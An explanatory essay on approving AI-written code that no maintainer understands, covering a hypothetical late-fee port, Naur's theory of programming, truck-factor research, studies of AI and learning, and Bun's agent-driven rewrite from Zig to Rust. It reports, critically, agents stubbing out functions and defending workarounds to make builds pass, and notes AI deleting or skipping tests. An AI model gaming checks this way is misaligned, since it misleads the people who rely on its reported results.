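# Overseeing AI changes to code that no current maintainer understands

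## What does it mean to approve a change to code that nobody understands?

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it takes effect. Most software companies have some form of code review, and Google says that essentially every change there goes through it. The practice developed around an author who could explain the change and a reviewer who could read it and ask questions.

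AI has unsettled that arrangement because an agent, an AI system that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps with little human input, can produce a change that no person composed. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, reports that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes about 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey in which only 26% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey. Companies also use agents on old systems that their own staff can no longer explain, and somebody still has to approve the result.

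### One change, from edit to release

Suppose a company's billing system contains a routine for late fees. The routine charges 1.5% of the unpaid balance and cuts off fractions of a cent instead of rounding them. It charges nothing to accounts opened before 1991, and nobody recorded why. The routine belongs to a legacy system, meaning software still in use whose authors, documents or tests are largely gone. The company wants to switch off the old platform, so an engineer asks an agent to port the routine to a newer language. This is a small migration, which means moving a working system to another language, framework or platform while keeping its behaviour.

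The agent works on a copy of the code. GitHub, a site where many teams keep their code, sells an agent of this kind. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent gets a temporary environment, explores the code, edits it on a branch (a separate line of work that leaves the main version alone) and runs the automated tests. A session can last up to 59 minutes, and all of this can happen before a person looks at anything.

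Then the agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that waits for approval before joining the main version. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, it shows the reviewer a description, the branch's history, the results of automated checks, and the diff, which lists the lines added and removed. Many of the checks are tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones.

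The pull request now waits for a maintainer, who is responsible for keeping the system working and approving changes to it. Teams differ in what they ask of maintainers. Google divides approval into three permissions, and one reviewer often holds all three. Another engineer confirms that the code is understandable and does what its author claims. Someone trained in the programming language checks that the code follows good practice. An owner of that part of the codebase decides whether the change belongs there, and usually asks, among other things, "Do we have the expertise to maintain it within our team?" The team responsible for the late-fee routine already lacked that expertise before the agent changed the code.

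Once the approvals are in, a person or a script merges the change into the main version, and the team releases that version to customers. In *Who Approved This?*, a case study of a financial-technology startup, Manji (2026) points out that an approval on GitHub records an account, a revision, a state and a time, but not what the reviewer read, if anything. Under the rules in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the engineer who asked the agent for the change cannot supply a required approval. It must come from another reviewer, who may well know less about late fees than the engineer does.

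### What counts as understanding

The word "understand" is too vague to help a reviewer much unless it is defined by what a person can do. Peter Naur largely provided such a definition in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), which argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads and that the program text is secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory can do a thing and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can relate each part of the code to something in the world, say why the part is the way it is, and respond sensibly to requests for modifications.

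Naur argued from experience, not from experiments. One of his cases was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge of the system and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. Other groups, which ran individual installations and had full documentation, regularly got stuck on problems that these programmers solved easily.

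A person understands a piece of code to the extent that they can predict the effect of a change to it, say why it is there, and diagnose a failure. Someone can have some of these abilities without the others. A competent engineer can read the late-fee routine in a minute and predict that ordinary rounding would raise the fee by one cent on exactly half of all possible balances. (The fee in cents is 3/200 of the balance in cents, and the leftover fraction is half a cent or more as often as it is less.) If an account from 1989 never shows a fee, the same engineer can find the line responsible. But the engineer cannot say why the exemption exists, and so cannot say whether the new version can drop it. The company may have promised those customers the exemption by contract, or a program no longer in use may have been unable to handle their records, and the code would look the same in either case.

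Understanding is also relative to a task. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) defines comprehension this way, and measures it by planting faults in code and recording how many a person finds and how fast. The faults include off-by-one numbers, reversed conditions and swapped arithmetic signs, the kind of mistakes that would matter in a fee calculation. The measure suits diagnosis well, but it captures much less of why the code is the way it is, which often isn't recorded in the code at all. For that reason, Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, treats a system as three layers: the code, the goals and constraints behind it, and the team's shared understanding. The code can be in good order even when the other two have deteriorated.

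Programmers have begun to use the term "comprehension debt" for the gap between what the code contains and what the team can explain. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) credits the term to Jason Gorman. A team can find messy code by inspecting files, but it can't find this gap that way. According to *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), the gap may go unnoticed until a change or an incident requires the missing knowledge.

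### Three ways for nobody to understand

"Nobody understands this code" can describe quite different situations, and they leave a reviewer with different places to look.

In the late-fee case, the people who wrote the code have left. Somebody once knew the reason for the exemption, and it may still be recoverable from a retired colleague or an old contract. Drawing on his own career, Osmani (2026) writes in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* that the repository of such a system, which holds the code and its history, no longer fully describes how the system behaves, because institutional knowledge and other teams' expectations exist outside it. He puts billing in his "red" zone, where an agent should work only with a person pairing on every step, or not at all.

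Other systems were always too large for one person to understand. At Spotify, agents work on 20 million lines of code, according to Anthropic's *Q&A* with the company's chief architect. Storey notes that software development never required one person to understand an entire system, only enough shared understanding across the team to change it safely. In these systems the knowledge is spread across many people, and the difficulty is finding the person who has the relevant part. For example, someone in accounts may know that a month-end program recalculates every late fee as a cross-check, while the engineers in billing have never heard of the program.

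The newest situation is code that an AI wrote and no person ever understood. Storey argues that developers build a partial mental model of even messy code as they write it, but can accept generated code without building one. A study by Oertel and colleagues gives this some support. In it, 35 people each solved one small programming task by hand and another with a chat model, then searched the results for planted faults. On average, they found 11% more faults in the code they had written themselves and finished 20% faster. The tasks were single functions and the model was a modest one with its reasoning mode off, so we can't infer much from the sizes of these effects about a large change by a current agent. Still, the effects are in the direction one would expect, and an agent that works alone for an hour involves its user less than a chat does.

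AI-written code may also have no original reason for a team to recover. If an agent adds an exemption that nobody asked for, the team can ask a model why it is there and will probably get a fluent answer, even though nobody decided to add it. Osmani mentions a view that a project is already inherited as soon as an agent delivers code without its user having made each decision. The port of the late-fee routine would have both problems, because nobody would know why the old rule existed and no person would have written the code that now carries it out.

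Even Anthropic has not settled how much understanding a company should insist on. Its head of product for Claude Code said, in remarks reported by the technical publisher O'Reilly, that the company still expects engineers to understand every line an agent creates, partly so that they can respond quickly to incidents. Anthropic sets a much lower bar in its playbook for customers, where human reviewers concentrate on whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable.

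### Two questions about one diff

The reviewer of the late-fee port must decide whether the diff matches its description and whether it breaks anything that depends on the old behaviour. Engineers call such a break a regression, meaning behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it.

A reviewer can mostly check the claim by reading the code carefully. If the description says the fees will stay the same, a reviewer who knows both languages can compare the old routine with the new one and look for the rate, the cut-off fractions and the 1991 date. A port is harder to check than an ordinary edit because the diff shows one file deleted and another added, with no matching lines to compare, but it still contains all the code the reviewer needs.

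A reviewer who reads only the diff can miss a regression. Suppose the agent rounds late fees to the nearest cent, a natural choice, and states this in the description. The diff matches the description. But at the end of the month, the cross-checking program in accounts, which still cuts off fractions of a cent, rejects about half of the late fees. The reviewer would not see that program in the diff, because it didn't change. The agent may not have seen it either, since GitHub's agent can by default consult only the repository it is working in. The tests might also miss the problem. Any balance that is a multiple of two dollars produces a fee in whole cents, so tests at $100, $250 and $1,000 pass whether the code rounds fractions or cuts them off.

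The exemption can also fail in a way that is even harder to notice. Suppose the new platform stores the day someone copied each record across as the account's opening date. The ported line still exempts accounts opened before 1991 and looks faithful to the original, but no account meets the condition any more. A reviewer could study both versions of the code and still miss the fault, because it is in the data.

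Reviewers ran into this limit even without AI. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) analysed answers from 1,327 reviewers about changes that span several files. Of these reviewers, 37.7% reported difficulty judging a change's overall impact, especially when critical context lay outside the modified files, and 21.8% had trouble telling whether anything that should have been changed had been missed.

In an example from Anthropic's playbook, an agent adds a panel to an insurer's website that requests claim data every time the screen redraws. The code works, but the older system behind it accepts only 50 requests a second, so the project's written plan requires the panel to store its results. An AI reviewer with access to the plan catches the fault, which it would have missed from the diff alone. The late-fee routine has no such plan, nor any other specification (a statement, separate from the code,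 of what the system should do). A reviewer therefore has to look for its dependants in other programs, in the data and among the people who use the output.

The two engineers Manji surveyed made the same distinction from experience. They said review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values, but added little when one of them read only the diff. Two people at one startup are weak evidence, but the late-fee case is a reason to believe them.

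### What an approval can rest on

Four things can support an approval: a person's reading, another model's reading, tests or proofs, and observation in use.

Practitioners put a good deal of weight on a person's reading when an AI wrote the change. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about what evidence they consider sufficient for approval. For AI-authored changes, 55.2% chose their own reasoning through critical cases, compared with 28.5% for human-authored changes, and they relied less on test coverage. These are the standards people say they apply, which may be stricter than what they do when busy. For the port, such reasoning would mean working through what happens to a balance whose fee ends in a fraction of a cent, and to an account from 1990.

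An AI reviewer is another model that reads a change to look for faults, usually in a separate session from the model that wrote it. Companies disagree about whether its approval should count. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), since September 2026 administrators can let the AI reviewer's approval count toward the number of approvals a repository requires, though the setting is off by default. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the company runs its reviewer on nearly every internal pull request, but approval is "still a human call". A model that reads only the diff would miss the program in accounts, just as a person would.

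Tests and proofs let reviewers check a change by running the code or reasoning formally about it, instead of reading it. GitHub's guide to reviewing AI-generated code puts automated tests first, and warns reviewers to watch for tests that the AI deleted or skipped instead of fixing. Where no specification exists, a team can still write characterization tests, which record what the existing code does, whether or not it is correct, and fail if that behaviour changes. A proof could cover every possible balance, while tests cover only a sample. But someone must first state what to prove, and for the late fee that includes deciding what to do about 1991.

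Observation in use means releasing the change, perhaps to a few customers at first, and being ready to reverse it. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring tools and so has an interest in the method, reports that its merges on peak weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 as AI came to write most of its new code. Incidents grew at roughly the same rate. The company now aims to make each failure easy to contain rather than to keep the number of failures from rising. Observation in use suits failures that somebody notices quickly and can undo. An overcharge of one cent sets off no alarm, and the lost exemption may go unnoticed until a customer of more than thirty-five years writes in to ask about a fee.

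## How do teams lose their understanding of a system, and does AI help or harm?

Naur believed that programmers could never write down their whole theory of a program. If he was right, a company that loses its programmers loses part of the program, even if every file and document survives. He reasoned that to modify a program, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and therefore where it belongs in the existing structure. He held that nobody can reduce this kind of resemblance to a list of criteria, just as nobody can for faces or the taste of wine.

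One of his examples was a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. A second group set out to extend the original group's compiler to a slightly larger language on a different computer. They had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and access to the original authors. In several major cases, they still proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, instead of using facilities that the documentation discussed at length. The original authors spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the original authors' guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

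Naur calls a program alive while a team that has its theory controls changes to it, and dead once that team breaks up. A dead program can still run and produce useful results. Its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

### What would count against the theory

The theory predicts that a new team will do well if its programmers work alongside their predecessors for a while. If they inherit only the code and the documents, their changes should work but gradually spoil the program's structure, and better documents shouldn't help much. The clearest counterexample would be a new team that took over a large program from its files alone and modified it for years without this decay.

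Naur called it "strictly impossible" to revive a program's theory from documentation alone, but he also warned that revival is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original. These statements are compatible only if he meant that the original theory can't be recovered that way. This weaker claim is more plausible, and it is much less alarming because a maintainer can manage with a different theory as long as it predicts the effects of changes well enough. Naur also thought that new teams would nearly always have some knowledge of the old team's theory. If so, few real handovers can test the stronger claim that no theory can be revived from documentation alone.

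### Counting the people a project depends on

The truck factor, named after a joke about people being hit by a truck, is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project in serious trouble. People worried about this before the term existed. In 1994, an employee of the US standards institute told the mailing list for the Python programming language about a meeting where the main objection to using Python was its dependence on its creator.

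Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, computed the number from a project's commit history, the record of who changed which file and when. They gave each developer a degree of authorship (DOA) for each file:

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number of changes other people have made. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three quarters of the file's highest score. The algorithm then removes developers one at a time, starting with the one who is an author of the most files, and stops once fewer than half the files have an author left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

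Suppose Ana created a file, and she and Ben each changed it ten times. Ana scores 5.26 and Ben scores 4.16, which is 79% of her score, so both are authors. If Ben had made only five changes, he would not be an author.

Of 133 popular systems on GitHub, 65% had an estimated truck factor of one or two, meaning that losing one or two people could put the project in serious trouble. The core of the Linux operating system had a truck factor of 57. Developers of 62 systems gave usable responses to a survey about these results. Excluding unclear answers, developers of 84% of systems at least partly agreed with the list of main authors, but developers of only 53% agreed that losing those people would cause trouble. The estimate can depend heavily on which files the researchers include. Homebrew, a tool for installing software, had a truck factor of 250 when its thousands of contributed installation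 recipes were counted and 2 when they were left out.

AI can also make the measure overstate what engineers know. The formula gives creating a file as much weight as nearly seven later changes, so an engineer who commits an agent's file under their own name gets full credit for knowing it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) addresses how AI-written code distorts estimates of expertise. A company that uses commit history to find out who understands its billing code may get a list of engineers who committed AI-written code without understanding it.

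### What happens when they leave

In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) studied actual developer departures in 1,932 popular GitHub projects. They counted a developer as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent one. By this standard, 315 projects (16%) lost all their key developers at some point. Of these, 128 (41%) recovered, meaning at least one new person took on enough of the files to become a key developer. In 86% of the recoveries, only one new key developer was needed.

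Some of these recoveries are hard to reconcile with the strong version of Naur's claim. In 52% of them, everyone who took over had contributed before the loss and could have learned some of the theory of the program from the old team. In another 41%, about 50 projects, the new key developers were all newcomers. These projects are the closest thing here to a counterexample, but a weak one. The researchers measured whether somebody took over the files, not whether the structure stayed sound afterwards, and newcomers may still have been able to write to the old developers. The surviving projects were also small, with a median of 54 files when their developers left. The failures are weak evidence for Naur's claim too, since volunteers may simply have lost interest.

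The developers' own accounts fit his theory better. When the researchers asked in 2015 what would soften the loss of key people, documentation was by far the most common answer. In the 2019 survey, Avelino and colleagues asked people who had actually taken over a project what had helped them. Twelve of the 29 who answered mentioned friendly and active owners or members, and documentation was not among the categories of answers. The sample is small and includes only successful takeovers, so it doesn't show how many people failed when they had good documents but nobody to ask.

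These were mostly volunteer projects, whereas a company can pay someone to stay or hire a replacement. One developer in the earlier survey said that if the key people left, the project would just hire more. A company can pay to find someone willing to do the work, but a new hire still starts without the theory.

### The COBOL workforce

The usual example of knowledge leaving through retirement is COBOL, a business programming language from 1959 that banks and governments still use. There is less evidence about its workforce than the story's popularity suggests. *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (Lei, Zou and colleagues, 2025) refers to a declining number of COBOL developers but gives no headcount. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) states that the original developers have often retired and taken their knowledge with them.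 Both are technical papers about documentation, not surveys of who works on COBOL or how old they are. The decline is plausible, but these sources can't establish its size or speed.

There is better evidence that documentation is poor. Lei and colleagues extracted 2,316 functions (named blocks of code) from 14 open-source COBOL projects and looked for comments by the original developers that two reviewers agreed were correct. They found such comments for 243 functions, about one in ten. Code inside a bank may be better or worse documented. Either way, replacing such code without understanding it is expensive. Lei and colleagues also cite a migration at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that took five years and cost $749.9 million.

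### How AI adds to the loss

Comprehension debt can put a team in the position Naur described even if nobody has left. Some teams take on this debt knowingly. A participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes the working rule: "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward." When a bug appeared, some teams asked the AI to fix it and then ran the tests. This keeps the software working, but the team understands it no better than before and depends on the AI a little more.

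How much AI a team uses is a poor guide to how much debt it has. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that someone can delegate a lot to AI and still check and explain everything, while a single opaque component in a critical place can create a large debt.

The best evidence that AI can reduce learning in the first place comes from a randomised experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Fifty-two programmers, more than half of them with at least seven years' experience, worked on two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. A random half had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The other half had only web search and the instructions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and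 then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in a hundred if AI made no difference. *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, an unofficial summary, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper also puts the gap at 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster. Its largest deficit was on debugging questions, which test the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code most needs. That deficit may have arisen because people without AI made more errors (a median of three, compared with one for the AI group) and had to work out the causes themselves.

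How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
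| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Asked repeatedly for debugging or checks | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

This table is weak evidence for how people should use the assistant. Participants chose how to use it, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway, and the top row includes only two people. Still, people who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it, which suggests that thinking matters more than typing.

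The experiment lasted about an hour and involved a new library, not a system that the participants had to maintain. It doesn't seem to have been directly replicated, but later work addresses some of these gaps. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026), 54 computer science students built a web version of a tic-tac-toe variant. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that supplied only short generic snippets, so its students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group produced more accurate games but did much worse on questions about their own code.

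Everyone then had to extend their game with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better, but it had started from better code, and it did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version. Within the agent group, the seven students who accepted edits file by file averaged 78% on comprehension, against 62% for the six who let edits through automatically, but the seven had also known more at the start. Both averages were below the chatbot group's. This is worrying if engineers are expected to learn a system by approving changes to it, although the participants were students working on a game, not maintainers who would work on a system for years.

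In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to maintenance. They asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar 3,818-line application, first without GitHub's Copilot assistant and then with it. With Copilot, the students worked faster and passed more tests, but their understanding of the code did not improve significantly. One would expect some improvement from the order alone, because the students had already spent half an hour in the same code before using Copilot. With 15 people, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

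The harm looks smaller when code written with AI is compared with code that someone else wrote. Oertel and colleagues also tested people on code they had never seen. Participants found 66.9% of the planted faults in it, compared with 80% in the code they had produced with a chat model, and took about twice as long per fault (87 seconds against 42). Working with a chat model evidently taught them something about the resulting code. Unseen code is the relevant comparison for a team that has already lost its experts, and an engineer who works through a rewrite with AI may end up knowing more about the system than anyone has for years, provided they pay attention. One participant described accepting the code once the tests passed and leaving the rest as "a problem for my future self".

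None of this shows that AI is eroding programmers' knowledge across the industry. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) observes that experiments can measure learning but are small, and that companies' large sets of usage data don't record what anyone learned.

### What AI can recover

The argument that AI helps is that models make lost knowledge easy to recover. A model can go through code that no engineer has time to read, map which parts call which, and write the documentation that the original developers never wrote. In an undocumented COBOL system, a model could add a description to every function.

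The method that Lei and colleagues tested built such descriptions from the bottom up. A model trained partly on COBOL explained each function from its code, its variables and the functions it calls. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, tidied these explanations. Many COBOL files are longer than the 8,192 tokens (fragments of text) that the first model could take in, so for long files GPT-4o-mini also merged the explanations into an account of the file. It then combined the accounts of files into a description of the whole project, using a map of which files call which.

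A model acting as judge gave the function explanations an average of 6.01 out of 10, compared with 5.57 for a baseline method. It rated the project descriptions at least as good as the developers' own in 9 of 11 cases. Current models are far stronger than the ones in this study, so the scores probably understate what is possible now. But a maintainer can't tell from an average of 6 how often an explanation is wrong, or whether the errors fall in the lines that matter. The researchers also needed reliable comments to compare against, so they took their references from the documented minority of the code.

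Most of the code is undocumented, so there is nothing to compare an explanation with. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* proposes to combine several automatic measures into a confidence estimate, which would separate explanations reliable enough to use from those that need an expert's review. This could save experts a lot of time, but it is less useful to a company whose experts have all retired.

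People also have to learn from an accurate explanation. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered four questions about pieces of code, with or without AI help. They averaged 3.22 correct answers with AI help and 3.23 without it. About half of the attempts earned full marks, so the code may have been too easy to reveal a benefit from AI help, and results could differ for harder legacy code. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* reports practitioners' concern that a plausible AI explanation does not necessarily give people a lasting understanding.

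A model is much more likely to recover what code does than why it does it. The behaviour is in the code, and an engineer can check it by running an example. A model can find within seconds that accounts opened before 1991 pay no late fee, and an engineer can confirm this with one test account. The reason for the exemption, however, lies in the company's history. If somebody recorded it in an old contract or email, a model with access to the archive might find it faster than any person could, but otherwise the model can only guess. A guess may help an engineer decide whom to ask or which year's contracts to open, but running the code can't confirm it. Documentation that mixes such guesses with descriptions of behaviour could be worse than none, because later readers couldn't tell them apart.

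Naur instead advised companies to discard a dead program's text and let the new team solve the problem afresh. He thought this would cost no more than reviving the old program and would be more likely to produce a viable one. Agents have since made rewriting far cheaper. But his advice assumed that the new team would build its own theory of the program by doing the work, and a team that leaves the rewriting to an agent may not build one.

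## What happened when agents rewrote systems too large for anyone to read?

In 2026, the teams behind GitHub Copilot and Bun, a toolkit for JavaScript developers, each used agents to rewrite a large working system in Rust. Both rewrites went into use although no one had read all of the new code. Bun's team replaced everything in one change of more than a million lines, while GitHub's team replaced one component at a time over about three and a half months.

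Programmers used to advise strongly against rewriting large systems. In a well-known essay from 2000, Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) cites that essay, lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, and argues that agents have changed the economics. It also says that rewrites suit agents especially well because the old program serves as a specification they can always check their work against.

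### Why Bun changed languages

Bun runs JavaScript programs, installs the packages they need, bundles their files and tests them. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, in the language Zig. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner now works there. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is by far the fullest account of the port from Zig to Rust. Sumner mostly used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to do it. He therefore has an interest in the port's reputation, but he is frank about what went wrong.

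He left Zig because of problems with memory management. A Zig program has to release each piece of memory exactly once. If it never does, it slowly uses up the machine's memory. If it releases a piece too early or twice, it may crash. Bun has to combine this manual system with JavaScript's automatic one, which kept causing leaks and crashes. In ordinary Rust code, the compiler rejects many of these mistakes, and the language releases memory automatically when nothing can reach it any more.

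Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to port it by hand, during which they couldn't fix bugs or add features. He says they would never have ported it by hand.

### The port, step by step

Sumner decided to replace everything at once and to translate as literally as possible. Each Zig file would become a Rust file with the same structure, and the team would make the code more natural Rust later. Bun's test suite gave him an unusual advantage. It was in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that Bun runs, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions.

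Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how the common patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the result as a porting guide. Memory lifetimes were harder, because Rust code has to make clear how long each piece of memory must last, and the Zig code often left this unstated. Agents went through every field of every data structure, traced how the program used it and proposed a lifetime for it. Two other agents reviewed each proposal, and the results went into a table for later agents to consult. Sumner read over this material himself.

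He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others checked it against the Zig original and the guides, and a fourth applied their corrections. He used this loop, with small variations, for the rest of the project.

The reviewers were instances of the same model in separate sessions. They saw the diff but none of the reasoning behind it, and they had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, an agent had written code that called a library to close a connection to another program. The library closes such connections a moment later and then frees their memory. But Rust would already have freed that memory automatically, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the fault. The move to Rust was supposed to prevent this kind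 of bug, but the compiler can't check what a library written in another language does.

Within about two minutes of the full run starting, agents that shared one copy of the code were running commands that set aside, restored and discarded each other's unfinished work. Sumner had the instructions changed so that agents could only commit specific files, and he divided the work among four copies of the code with 16 agents on each. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Two reviewing agents checked every line, but none of the code ran yet.

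The next list of tasks came from compiler errors. Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster, and untangling the dependencies between them exposed about 16,000 errors. A script saved the errors to files, grouped by package, and the 64 agents worked through them in teams of one fixer, two reviewers and one agent that applied the reviewers' corrections. Compiler errors make good tasks because each one points to a specific place in the code, and anyone can confirm that it is gone.

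An agent can also remove a compiler error without solving the problem behind it. After Sumner asked for every package to compile, the agents began replacing troublesome functions with empty stubs and writing long comments to defend their workarounds. He added a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and reports that both habits stopped within a few hours.

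When the program first compiled, it crashed on startup. The agents fixed the crashes command by command and then turned to the test suite, which on Linux has 60,624 tests that make 1,386,826 checks. Two days after the first run on the team's build servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On some platforms, the suite passed and then failed again as the agents kept changing the code.

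On May 14, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner confirmed that the servers were really running the tests, tried some commands on his own machine, and merged the port into Bun's main version, adding 1,009,272 lines. The port had taken 11 days and would have cost an outside customer about $165,000 in model use. Sumner was ready to commit to the rewrite but "not yet confident enough to release it".

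### What Sumner read himself

Sumner doesn't claim to have read every added line, which would have meant reading more than one line a second, day and night, for those 11 days. He spent most of the time monitoring the agents and reading their output for problems. For the final change, he checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences between the Zig and the Rust and enforcing the guides. He also reports "manually reading a lot of the code myself side-by-side".

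He doesn't say how much "a lot" was or how he chose the files. He also doesn't report how often the AI reviewers missed a fault, so it is hard to know how far to trust their approval. If he read mostly the riskiest code, even a modest sample could have been very useful, but readers can't tell from his account whether he did.

To review such a change, Sumner relies on a test suite that doesn't depend on the language, adversarial review by models, and a habit of fixing the process that generates the code instead of fixing the code by hand. The last changes what a maintainer approves. When the agents wrote stubs, Sumner changed an instruction and let the agents redo the work instead of going through the stubs himself. This makes sense when the same mistake appears in hundreds of files, since one correction can remove every instance. It works less well for a mistake that occurs once, because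 a single odd line gives nobody a reason to suspect the process.

### Two of the nineteen regressions

By the time Sumner published his account on July 8, people had found 19 regressions, and the team had fixed all of them. He attributes most of them to code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One of the clearest examples involves an assertion, which is a check that a programmer puts into the code for something that should always be true. Without the surrounding detail, the two versions of the line look like this:

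```
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
```

The line adds a file to the list that Bun's development server uses to refresh a web page while a programmer edits it, then checks that the file landed in the expected position. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates what is inside the parentheses before calling it, and the file always gets added. In Rust, `debug_assert!` is a macro, which the compiler expands or removes before the program runs. The compiler keeps it in the debug builds that programmers use for testing, but in the release builds that customers use, it removes the whole line, including the part that adds the file.

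The Rust version therefore worked in debug builds but failed in release builds, where page refreshing broke for some projects that used the React library. A reviewer who compared the lines would have seen the same function, file and comparison, and using `debug_assert!` for a check is normal practice in Rust. To catch the fault, a reviewer had to notice that this check also changed something and know that the two languages treat the contents of an assertion differently. All the necessary evidence was in the diff, so this was a failure of reading, and two AI reviewers had also read the line.

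The other example is the size of the overflow blocks Bun uses when its list of long filenames is full. The Zig code set each block to a quarter of the list's size, or 2,048 names, while the Rust code set it to 64. A comment above the line described the value as a placeholder until a later phase of the port, but nobody replaced it in that phase.

The figures in Sumner's account make it possible to reconstruct the effect. The first list holds 8,192 names (four times 2,048), and there is room for 4,095 overflow blocks:

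- with blocks of 2,048, the limit is 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048, or about 8.4 million names
- with blocks of 64, the limit is 8,192 + 4,095 × 64, or 270,272 names

Real projects reached the lower limit and triggered an old bug that the agents had copied from the Zig code. The code tried to use one block more than the list had room for. In the Zig version, a project would have needed more than eight million filenames to trigger the bug. Rust's release builds check for this kind of overrun, so Bun stopped with an error. The Zig version on macOS and Linux had no such check and would have written past the end of the list, which could have been worse.

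A reader could miss the number for a different reason than they could miss the assertion. The value 64 is legal, the code compiles, and a project with a few thousand files works correctly. The line and its comment show that something is unfinished, but not that it matters. To see that, a reviewer needs to know the number of blocks, which comes from elsewhere in the code, and roughly how many filenames a large project has, which isn't in the code. A text search for words such as "stand-in", though, would probably have found the line in seconds.

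Other regressions were smaller. Bun crashed on certain text files with an odd number of bytes, because the Zig code had silently ignored the last byte and the Rust code did not. One command displayed a package called oxfmt as "oxfmtr". The whole test suite had passed before the merge, so its more than a million checks evidently did not cover these cases.

### Kelley's objection

Andrew Kelley leads the Zig project, which lost its best-known user when Bun left. Within a day of Sumner's post, Kelley replied with *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He argues that Sumner contradicts himself by complaining of endless bugs in the Zig version, all of which got past the test suite, and then relying on that suite to approve a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Kelley asks why a suite that missed the bugs in the old code would catch them in the new code.

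This is a good objection, and the 19 regressions partly confirm it. But testing a port is easier than searching for bugs, because the test suite only has to show whether the new version behaves differently from the old one. If both versions leak memory in the same place, the port hasn't made anything worse. A suite that exercises most of what the program does could therefore miss hundreds of old bugs and still catch most new ones. It will miss both old and new bugs in anything it doesn't exercise, as with the 270,273rd filename.

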